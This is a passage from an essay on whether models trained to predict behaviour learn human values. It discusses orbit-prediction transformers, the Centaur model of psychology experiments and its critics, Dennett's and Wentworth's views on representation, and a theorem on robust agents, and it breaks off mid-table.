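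This weakens the conclusion that the networks of Liu and colleagues work by computing ellipses or forces, because it rests on linear probes. The objection is stronger for the Keplerian result than for the Newtonian one. A network with 100 past positions can predict the next one in many ways, so the ellipse might be a by-product. With only two positions, the network needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict accurately. Even so, the probe could be detecting the result of the network's calculation. Changing the network's internal representation of the force would be a more direct test.

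The short-context network also had an easier problem than the original transformer. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, whereas the masses in Vafa and colleagues' simulations differed by up to a factor of ten. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but a network needs at least a third to learn from the orbit how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. The method that produced Newtonian forces would therefore have to change before it could work on the original data.

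### Design choices decided the structure

Despite these reservations, the orbit experiments of Liu and colleagues show that accuracy did not determine what the networks learned. The planets obeyed the same law in both cases, and the number of past positions each network received determined whether it learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force law. The long-context network, which learned the ellipses, predicted orbits better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. A developer who chose the network with the lower error would therefore have chosen the one that had not learned Newton's law.

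This is partly encouraging, because smoothness and locality are very general assumptions. Liu and colleagues did not have to build in the inverse-square law, whereas earlier researchers had recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data only by building Newton's laws of motion into a network. If equally general assumptions led networks to the causes of human behavior, developers could adopt them without first settling what people value.

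Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require no more. Nobody knows what context length would similarly lead a model to learn people's values. Shortening a language model's context would probably make it worse at learning them, since a person's values show up over years and the reasons for a remark may lie many pages back. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that inferring what someone wants from their behavior requires assumptions about how they act on their wants. The orbit experiments illustrate a similar dependence in real networks, where the choice of tokens and context length builds in some of the assumptions.

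### An epicycle-style model of a person

The man's habits are regular enough to model with actual epicycles. One term could repeat daily for his evening wine, another weekly for his regret, and a third monthly for the second glass on payday. If his routine changed, we could add terms until the fit was good again. A language model is far more flexible and would use different regularities, such as how people in bars usually phrase a regret and what their friends usually reply. But like the epicycles, it could predict both his orders and his regrets without containing anything that corresponds to what he cares about.

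This would be enough for many purposes, such as deciding how much wine to stock. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* considers whether the public would mind if science produced useful predictions that nobody understood, and cites the orbit experiment as a reason not to give up on understanding too quickly.

A model that had learned the man's daily and weekly patterns would have trouble predicting what he would do in a new situation. Suppose a doctor offers him a pill that takes away his desire for wine. If his regret is sincere, he will probably take it, and if he is only repeating what he has heard, he probably won't. The patterns would give the model no basis for choosing between these predictions, just as Ptolemy's circles for Mars don't help predict the path of a comet. The model might use stories about other people offered such pills, but those people may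 have regretted their drinking for different reasons.

A second failure would matter more for alignment. Developers might show a pretrained model a few examples of what people endorse on reflection and rely on it to generalize to everyone else. This resembles training the orbit transformer on a few true forces. An epicycle-style model could learn the examples but generalize by grouping people who talk alike, even if they want different things. The values it attributed to the man might also depend on whether it was reading his receipts, messages or conversations in the bar, much as the transformer's formula for gravity changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

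Researchers could look for this last symptom without knowing what the man values. If a model's answers about him change with the wording of the question or the type of record, they probably don't reflect a single set of considered values. Consistent answers would be more reassuring, but they could still be wrong, because a model that always mistook him for a contented drinker would also answer consistently.

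The comparison with planets fails here because the inductive bias probe requires a researcher to specify the true states in advance. Physicists can do this for orbits because they agree on Newton's law, or at least on how accurate it is. Psychologists have no such law, even for the simple laboratory choices predicted by Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments. To sort people into states by what they would endorse on reflection, a researcher would already need to know what they would endorse, which is what the model was supposed to reveal.

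It is also unclear whether human behavior follows a compact law. The force on a planet depends on a few quantities, but much of what a person does may come from a collection of habits, moods and half-remembered advice. A model made of many separate regularities could then describe large parts of that person accurately. It would still have to include the person's considered values wherever they affect behavior, but those values might be a small and untidy part of the model.

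Language models have one advantage over the orbit transformer, because their training text includes people's accounts, however unreliable, of their own reasons. But mistakes about values are harder to identify than mistakes about physics. A physicist who finds that a network's gravity follows the cosine of a cosine knows that the network is wrong. If a model ranks the man's evenings in the bar above his health, an observer who disagrees has to consider that the ranking may be more accurate than her own view of him.

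## Centaur: a test case in predicting human choices

Centaur is a language model trained on millions of choices that people made in psychology experiments. It predicts participants' choices more accurately than the models psychologists have built by hand for particular tasks. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether it has captured anything of how people think. Their disagreement, like the argument about values, is about whether accurate prediction of behavior shows that a model has learned what causes it.

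### Ten million choices as text

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, first assembled Psych-101, a dataset covering 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The tasks include choosing between slot machines, recalling digits, picking the odd one out of three objects and deciding between lotteries. The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as text. Each participant's whole session became one document containing the instructions, what the participant saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next.

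The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, to predict the key presses. They left the original weights as they were and added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + α · XL₁L₂

Here α scales the adapter's contribution, and L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices, 8 numbers wide in Centaur. If W were 8,000 by 8,000, it would contain 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together would contain 128,000. In total, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the model's size. The loss counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so this training, like pretraining, optimized only for prediction.

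Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed increasingly from those in Psych-101. The table gives average losses in nats, so lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
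| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for a loss of 0.56. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the original version, participants choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other, and then choose an alien who may or may not give them treasure. In the new version, they traveled by magic carpet. The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no logic experiments. Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama in six other kinds of experiment outside Psych-101, including moral decisions and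 economic games, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the six.

The psychologists' models had a disadvantage in the middle two rows, because Binz and colleagues fitted them to the most similar experiment in Psych-101 and then applied them unchanged. Their loss of 0.98 with three slot machines is hardly better than the 1.10 (ln 3) from guessing. But the disadvantage probably doesn't explain Centaur's whole lead, because a model of the two-step task still had a loss of 0.59 when it was fitted to other participants in the magic-carpet experiment.

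### Brain activity and what the researchers claimed

Binz and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the activity of each brain region from each model's internal activity, in brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur gave better predictions than Llama at every layer they tested, and both did much better than a conventional cognitive model. In a second dataset, in which five people read sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007, and the improvement was not significant at any single layer.

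The predictions of brain activity for the two-step task were most accurate in the left motor cortex. Participants pressed the keys with their right hands, which the left motor cortex controls, so Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's ability to predict choices may explain the result. If so, much of the match with brain activity reflects the match with behavior.

The paper claims that Centaur can predict and simulate behavior in any experiment that can be put into words, and that its internal representations became more aligned with brain activity. It presents Centaur as a tool for developing theories and describes turning the model into a unified theory of cognition as future work. It does not claim that Centaur has learned what people value. The paper acknowledges that Psych-101 is biased toward Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations and contains little information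 about individual differences.

### The instruction to press J

The first worry is that Centaur might ignore the tasks and predict each key press mainly from the earlier ones. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the text described no task. They also found that, on other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

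Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the account of each trial. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks, and it beat Llama on two.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, whatever came before or after. The results followed the same pattern.
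- They deleted everything except the key presses. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models significantly on two of the four tasks.

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it was using at least some of what Liu and Ding had removed. They still conclude that it does not truly understand instructions, because a model that did would have answered J every time.

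This conclusion seems too strong. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the text showed a participant who did not always press J. A reader who understood the instruction perfectly would soon notice that the participant was ignoring it. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) similarly describes Centaur as reading the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. A fairer test would score only the first key press, before the participant has a chance to disobey.

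Centaur may also have failed because its extra training contained nothing like this order. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) warns against overlooking such auxiliary factors, which can make a model fail at something it can do. We can't tell from the experiment whether Centaur failed to understand the order or understood it but gave more weight to the participant's record.

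The result with only key presses is harder to explain away. People often repeat a key or alternate between keys, and a model can use these habits to predict their choices without knowing what the keys stand for. But a psychologist's model designed to explain how people learn from rewards may leave out such habits, which would make it easier to beat.

### What the predictions depend on

The most thorough reply to the shortcut criticism comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, who trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They removed information step by step from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

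R = (ln k − loss with altered text) / (ln k − loss with original text)

Guessing at random among k options gives a loss of ln k. If there are two options and the loss rises from 0.493 to 0.525, for example, then R = (0.693 − 0.525) / (0.693 − 0.493) = 0.84. R also averaged 0.84 after the instructions were removed. Replacing the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points" lowered the average to −0.12. With only the choices left, it was −0.26. On average, then, earlier choices alone were not enough to predict better than guessing.

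These results probably overstate how much the models relied on the details. A model that only lacked information could still score zero by guessing. Scores below zero mean that the models gave high probabilities to wrong choices, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. These were also smaller models related to Centaur, so Centaur itself might have responded differently. Even so, the results make it unlikely that key presses alone explain the success of this kind of training.

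In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers understand code. Centaur predicted the programmers' responses better than Llama in seven of the studies. Removing the earlier trials hurt Llama's predictions more than Centaur's, while removing the code or the task description narrowed Centaur's lead. But its lead was especially large when the text contained no useful information. They think this is because Centaur had learned to expect single-character answers, so part of its advantage came from knowing the format.

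It is less certain how far such training carries over to new experiments. On familiar experiments, all fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best model without the extra training, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Most of the fourteen were smaller than that model, which put them at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to the experiments in Psych-101. This would have been hard to predict from their accuracy on familiar experiments, where the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely differed by only 0.028 nats, compared with 0.244 on the new ones.

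### A memory for 256 digits

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues never tested the model severely, and that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in their tests, whereas people usually manage about seven, and they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that some cognitive scientists doubt whether Centaur's results generalize.

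The digit result makes sense because a transformer can access every token in its context, so it doesn't have to hold the digits in a small working memory. Psych-101 includes people's attempts to recall digits, but a model can learn how often people fail at the usual lengths without learning why.

Centaur's makers advertised it as a simulator for any experiment that can be put into words. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) argue that a simulator need not explain anything, but must reproduce human behavior beyond known experiments. By this standard, the digit result counts against Centaur, even though no ordinary experiment asks people to recall 256 digits, and even if nobody expects Centaur to work like a brain. Centaur had some success with response times. People tend to take longer over choices that are harder to predict, and Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for the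 timing better than Llama's did.

People's cognitive limits also matter for inferring their values. Suppose a participant picks the worse of two slot machines because she has forgotten which one paid more. Her choice was a mistake, so it isn't evidence that she doesn't want the money. A model with perfect recall can predict the choice from how often people in her position pick the worse machine, but it may not represent the forgetting that makes the choice a mistake.

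### Behavior without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise Psych-101 but argue that Centaur leads toward a model of "behavior sans cognition". Any serious theory of cognition rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes or people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if it were in the data, and Orr and colleagues expect it would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not.

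Binz and colleagues did run a test that included non-human behavior. In the original study, people tried to predict the moves of human players and of an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur, simulating these participants, correctly predicted the human players 64 percent of the time and the artificial agent 35 percent, much as the participants had. This shows that the trained model has some human tendencies, but it does not answer the objection from Orr and colleagues, which concerns what the same method would have learned from different data. A network trained on the choices of creatures that enjoy losing money might have learned their tendencies just as easily.

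Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur is large compared with its data, with 7,000 parameters for every choice. That figure exaggerates the problem, because Centaur's developers trained only the adapters, which have about ten parameters per choice. But with that many, the model could still learn plenty of regularities that have nothing to do with how people think. The evidence is also limited because the participants did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur read descriptions of them. For a like-for-like comparison, researchers would have to give people the text versions too.

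### From the same output to the same mechanism

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that Centaur's success is not special. They gave five general-purpose language models a description of the two-step task and a file with its reward scheme, without training them on Psych-101. The models' losses when predicting human choices were between 0.54 and 0.58, close to the 0.51 that Binz and colleagues reported for Centaur.

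This comparison is weak. The file contained the outcome of the current trial, so the models had information about which alien was about to give treasure that participants did not. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld that information from two of the models, the models' losses rose to 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. The researchers also had to estimate the models' probabilities from repeated answers, while Binz and colleagues read Centaur's directly, so the scores are not strictly comparable. A brain comparison in the same paper has a similar weakness. General-purpose models produced patterns of brain activity that correlated at up to 0.93 with the human ones, but the researchers had given them an example of such a pattern.

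Their philosophical argument does not depend on these experiments. They use the name "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output. An airplane and a bird both fly, but we can't learn how a bird's wing works from the airplane's engine. Training rewarded Centaur for matching human choices, so we should expect a match whatever mechanism produces it.

They also list four things they think a system needs to do the two-step task as people do, including the ability to learn from each reward as it arrives and a memory that holds only a few items. Centaur meets one of the four requirements, keeping earlier events available. Without examining Centaur's internal activity, they concluded that it does not work out the value of each spaceship from the planets it may lead to. The orbit experiments are a reason for caution here, because a network can compute a quantity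 that nobody built into it.

A model may be able to learn human values without using the same mechanisms as people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* criticizes the tendency to dismiss a strategy merely because people don't use it, and a model could understand what someone wants without forgetting digits as he does. But it would have to distinguish what he wants from whatever makes him fail to get it, and matching his choices does not show that it can.

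### Using a predictor to find an explanation

A model that doesn't work the way people do can still help explain their behavior. Binz and colleagues give an example in which people chose between two products using yes-or-no ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. According to its description, people counted the positive ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this strategy predicted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but not nearly as well as Centaur.

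The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. For instance, the best and worst experts recommend product A, and everyone except the best expert recommends product B. Counting the ratings gives A two points and B three. If each expert counts half as much as the next better one, A gets 1 + 0.125 = 1.125 and B gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. The improved formula mixes the two scores, giving the second a weight of σ:

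- A: 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ)
- B: 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ)

A wins when 0.25σ is greater than 1 − σ, or when σ is above 0.8. The mixed formula fitted the participants' choices about as well as Centaur and, unlike Centaur, is easy to understand. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories developed from choices simulated by Centaur can also hold for real people. The paper's experiments used a close variant of this task, which suited Centaur because the trials were independent and participants got no feedback.

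Centaur did not have to resemble the participants internally in either case. The researchers used it to find which choices were predictable, then looked for the reason themselves. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually does. They argue that language models cannot yet provide the second kind but can already provide the first, for instance by learning grammar without a constraint that linguists thought necessary. The same seems true of Centaur. It may suggest what people could be weighing when they choose, but researchers need other evidence that people do weigh it.

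### Risk, delay and moral dilemmas

Most of Psych-101 has little to do with values. The clearest exceptions are the experiments on risk and delay, in which participants decide how much safety or time is worth to them. Moral dilemmas would bear on values more directly, but Psych-101 contains none, and Binz and colleagues used them only to test Centaur.

One of the risky choices is between 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant in the example takes the 3 points. There are at least three explanations:

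- Each extra point matters less to her than the one before. If the value of x points is √x, the gamble is worth 0.8 · √4 = 1.6 and the certain option √3 = 1.73.
- She cares only about the number of points but misjudges the odds. If she treats 80 percent as 70, the gamble is worth 0.7 · 4 = 2.8 points.
- She has been pressing the same key for a while and presses it again.

The first explanation attributes her choice to a preference, the second to a bias, and the third to neither. An assistant choosing for her should take the 3 points if the first is correct and the gamble if the second is. Psychologists can distinguish the three if they observe her choices over enough lotteries and assume a particular form for each explanation. But even if they find that she treats an 80 percent chance as if it were lower, this could be an error or a dislike of disappointment. They can't tell which from her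 choices alone, because different combinations of planner and reward function can produce the same choices.

In one experiment on risk and one on delay, Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models came from using the participant's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues estimated each experiment's noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given the randomness in people's responses. Centaur exceeded the ceiling in both because the estimate ignored patterns that depend on context. When it predicted each response separately, it only matched the psychologists' models and reached about half the ceiling.

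Earlier choices can reveal a preference. If someone has repeatedly turned down larger sums to avoid waiting, we would expect them to do so again. But in the delay experiment, each offer depended on the previous answer, because the researchers adjusted the sums until the participant found both options equally attractive. A model can learn the usual course of such a procedure and use it to predict the next answer.

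Oh and Gobet found that their models' predictions for this experiment changed when they shuffled the earlier trials. They consider the change correct, since the procedure could not have produced the shuffled order. But if a person's patience is stable, the same offers and answers are equally good evidence of it in any order. The change therefore suggests that the models were using something besides an estimate of patience, perhaps the procedure itself or the participant's growing boredom.

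Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on moral decisions using data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people judge whom a self-driving car should spare when someone has to die. Centaur predicted these judgments better than Llama, although its extra training had included no moral dilemmas. It may have learned something general about how people weigh outcomes, or it may simply have been better at the format, as Lehmen and colleagues suspected in some of their studies of programmers. Even perfect predictions would not show why people chose as they did. Someone who spares five pedestrians instead of one passenger may believe that it is better to save more lives, may want to look decent, or may find it easier to imagine herself as a pedestrian than as a passenger.

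## Containing information about values and representing them

In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth used a thought experiment to ask what it would mean for a predictive model to know human values. In it, a computer simulates a few people by tracking every molecule in their bodies. Given the right starting positions and the laws of physics, the simulation would predict everything they did, including whom they thought a self-driving car should spare.

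The simulation includes everything that affects behavior, so it must contain these people's values somewhere, just as the people themselves do. But the simulation is a list of positions and velocities, and no entry is labeled as anyone's values. An engineer who wanted another AI system to act on those values would need a rule that takes the list and returns what the people care about. Wentworth thinks finding this rule is the hard part. Any model that predicts people well enough contains their values in this weak sense, which makes step 4 of the inference true of it but doesn't support step 5.

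The same is true of things other than values. A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees, but nothing in it marks where one tree ends and the next begins. People who disagree about a tree can go and look at it, but two people could study the simulated man in the bar for years and still disagree about whether he really wants to drink less. Even knowing his complete policy and the complete mechanism behind it, they would still have to work out what the parts of the mechanism represent, as with Alice's poker hand.

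### What the Martians miss

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) discusses a similar case, which Robert Nozick had put to Dennett as an objection. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict the stock market days ahead from the motion of particles, and they never think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. The case raises the question of whether beliefs and desires are just an aid for creatures who can't do such calculations.

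Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have responded in the same way if he had used a different finger or a colleague had placed the order. In each case somebody decides to buy 500 shares, and the Martians have no notion of this.

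In another scene, a Martian and an Earthling compete at prediction. They hear a Mrs. Gardner learn by telephone that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake at an intersection miles away to avoid a collision, and he cannot explain how the Earthling succeeded without them.

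The Martians could answer any question about what would have happened with a different finger by rerunning the calculation. But they lack a summary of the answers, and Wentworth's engineer needs that kind of summary.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to say when such a pattern is real. He prints 900 dots as black and white stripes and adds random noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions may take fewer, and if it does, the stripes are a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed them. If a fraction p of the dots have the wrong color, information theory puts the average cost of the exceptions at about

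900 · [−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)] bits

This is 73 bits when 1 percent of the dots are wrong and 730 bits when 25 percent are. When 50 percent are wrong, it is the full 900 bits, and the pattern has disappeared.

Beliefs and desires compress behavior on a much larger scale. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess computer in it out of roughly 10 trillion cells. Applying the rule to every cell would give a perfect prediction of the grid, but someone who recognized the chess computer could predict its next move in moments by looking for a good one, at some risk of error.

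### Three conditions for representation

A representation has to carry information, be used because it carries that information, and be capable of being wrong. This is why the bartender represents what the man wants and the till does not. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes these three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and gives each a test that researchers could run on a language model. Suppose the property Z is whether a person in a story sincerely regrets his drinking, and h is the network's internal activity as it processes the story.

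- **Information.** The amount of information that the activity carries about Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If half the regrets are sincere, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts sincerity in new stories with an average loss of 0.3 bits, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.3, so the activity carries at least 0.7 bits.
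- **Use.** To test whether the network uses this information for its task, researchers change the activity so that it carries less information about sincerity and leave everything else in it alone. If the predictions get worse, the network was using the information.
- **Misrepresentation.** Harding's example of a mistake is a network that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If correcting that one reading improves the answer, the misreading helps explain the error.

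The molecular simulation passes the first test, but only with an enormously powerful probe. The second test is hard to apply. Harding checks whether a system uses some information with probes that could plausibly stand in for how the rest of the system reads the activity, but the rest of the simulation consists of physical laws acting on particles. A researcher also couldn't remove a simulated man's sincerity and leave everything else alone, because she would have to move his molecules. The simulation fails the third test because if it is right about every molecule, it must also be right about the man.

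The second test is hard to apply to values in a language model. Sincere regrets probably differ in wording from insincere ones, and the same network activity may encode both the sincerity and the wording. If an intervention disturbs both, worse predictions don't show which one the network was using. Some experiments try to separate the two.

Philosophers also disagree about the conditions. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that her account makes representation relative to a task, which limits how much it can explain. This matters for step 5 because a state that counts as representing the man's wishes when the task is to continue his letters may not count when the task is to choose his drink. The paper also omits the misrepresentation condition and points out that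 even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success in a limited domain. For example, a model that represented every expression of regret as sincere might still predict advice columns very well.

Millhouse (2021) suggests that a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program is enough to interpret the system as having it. By this standard, a perfect simulation of the man instantiates his values no better than he does, because a program that could read them off one could read them off the other. A language model would be useful to the engineer if a much shorter program could read the man's values off it.

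### Values as the best interpretation of behavior

Interpretationists hold that a person's beliefs and desires are just the pattern that makes the best sense of what the person does. This view offers one of the best arguments that a good predictor has learned what people value. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could make sense of a speaker whose language she doesn't know, and concluded that she has to assume he is mostly right and mostly reasonable. David Lewis asked in 1974 how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him, a problem that closely resembles Wentworth's. His solution also relied on principles about what reasonable people believe and want.

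For Dennett, a person believes something if that belief is part of the interpretation of him as a rational agent that best predicts his behavior. To find this interpretation, we work out what he ought to believe, given what he has seen, and what he ought to want, starting with things like survival, comfort and entertainment. We then predict that he'll do what makes sense given those beliefs and wants. If wants are whatever this method finds, there can't be a fact about what he wants that every good interpretation misses.

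The method also deals with some of the strange reward functions that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The reward function under which a person wants whatever he does is empty for the same reason. To claim that a person wants things that harm him, under Dennett's rules, we need a special story about how he came to want them.

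These rules are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer needs, so interpretationism is consistent with their theorem. It treats the assumptions as part of what it is to want something. Once an observer has these assumptions, more data does help. Dennett points out that the same thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. But if it could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and learn that Winnipeg is cold in December, its states could hardly be about anything but heat. People are far more complicated, and Dennett thinks the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a person is negligible in practice.

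However, he makes an exception for people who contradict or deceive themselves, because there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. The man who drinks every evening and regrets it every week could be one of them. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data, one simple and noisy, the other complicated and more accurate. Both make money, and both patterns are real. "He likes his wine" and "he is losing a struggle with wine" could be two such patterns. If neither is the correct one, a model that hasn't learned which to choose hasn't missed a fact about him. But an assistant still has to decide what to serve him, and there may be a fact about what he would endorse after reflection even if there is none about what he wants now.

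Language further complicates the interpretation because, as Dennett observes, people often have to state their desires more precisely than they feel them. For example, a waiter might ask a customer who orders baked beans how many he wants. Once the customer names a number, he has an interest in getting exactly that many. Similarly, the man's weekly remark may have begun as small talk and become a commitment because his friends remember it.

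Even if interpretationism is right about what people's values are, it does not imply that everyone who predicts people has found their values. Dennett's Martians predict people perfectly but miss the pattern altogether. The argument for step 4 needs a reason to think that a language model can't be like the Martians.

### Why limited learners need summaries

A network can't store a person molecule by molecule, so it has to summarize. Even an apple, described atom by atom, has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, according to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, but a handful of numbers, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes.

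Wentworth argues that the world itself largely determines which summaries are worth having. Suppose X is everything about some object, down to the molecules, and Y is something far away from it. Noise in between wipes out most of the detail, so that for some much smaller summary f(X),

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that works for predicting many different things, and Wentworth expects many different learners to arrive at it. If balls bounce around in a box for long enough, for example, tiny differences in their starting positions grow until only the number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box are still predictable. In an early test, Wentworth generated a random network of variables and compared two distant groups of 110 variables each. The information that one group carried about the other had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This fits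 the first half of his hypothesis, that a small summary holds the information relevant to distant parts of a system, but a test on random variables can't show whether the summaries match human concepts.

Trained networks provide some evidence that predictive models represent values as well as contain information about them. Image networks that nobody taught about trees often have a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth suggested that values are part of the concept of a person, much as branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. In 2020 he estimated a chance of about 70 percent that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would represent values in a similarly simple form.

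He later explained that he had meant the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, and he raised his estimate for those to at least 85 percent. He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. This is a large concession, because a model could have excellent concepts of wine, health and friendship without any concept of how much each matters to the man.

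His original claim still has some merit. What someone cares about affects their work, friendships and spending for decades, so a summary of it would help predict many distant things. But the definition favors whatever affects distant things, and the man's weak will does that as well as his values. The most useful summary may be that he drinks every evening and complains about it. It would include his considered values to the extent that they change what he does, and the definition doesn't require it to separate them from his habits.

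### How far the convergence reaches

Different learners may also need different summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for almost any concept, one could build an observer whose senses are too limited to form it; for example, a system that can't detect blue will have no concept of blue. A learner's purpose matters too. Traditional Polynesian navigators steered between two islands by imagining a third, which sometimes didn't exist, and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge.

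Wentworth answers that a learner's senses and purposes affect which abstractions it picks, but that it picks them from a discrete set. On this view, one mind may have the concept of snow while another lacks it, but no two minds have slightly different concepts of snow. This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples. Language models are also in a better position than most nonhuman observers to learn human concepts, since they are trained on text that people wrote using those concepts.

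*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest view, that learners may converge on a concept only if they share the right features. In evolution, sharks and dolphins developed similar shapes because both have to swim fast. Squid live in the same water but have no backbone, and they look completely different. Ordinary image classifiers recognize apples, yet a change too small for people to notice can make them classify an apple as a toaster. When researchers chose to train classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once, the classifiers learned more human concepts, and fooling them took changes that people could also see, such as coloring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur.

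Goodness could be like the apple, in that a model and its users might agree about nearly every ordinary case but disagree once a system searched for whatever scored highest on the model's concept. The essay leaves open which kind of concept goodness is. One commenter, who is otherwise sympathetic to natural abstractions, guesses that different kinds of agents would not reliably share it. The image classifiers give his guess some support, since they too performed well on normal tests, and nobody has shown that concepts of value are more robust than concepts of apples.

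### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The changes are interventions on these variables. The agent makes a decision and receives a utility, and its regret is again how far that utility falls short of the best possible.

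If the agent's regret is zero after every intervention in a large set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its utility, except in a few finely balanced environments. If its regret is at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ. The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the bartender bets on whether the man will have a second glass, which he tends to do when a certain colleague is there. We tell her that with probability q the owner will press a second glass on him, and that otherwise a friend will bring the colleague along. If θ is the chance that he has a second glass when a friend brings the colleague, she should bet on it once

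q + (1 − q) · θ > ½

If she switches at q = 0.375, then θ = (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.625 = 0.2. If we repeat this with the friend keeping the colleague away and she switches at the same point, her bets imply that the colleague makes no difference, which is correct if the two men merely share a payday. Someone who had only noticed that the colleague and the second glass go together would switch at different points and lose money.

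How much this supports step 4 depends on whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Predicting text | Serving the man |
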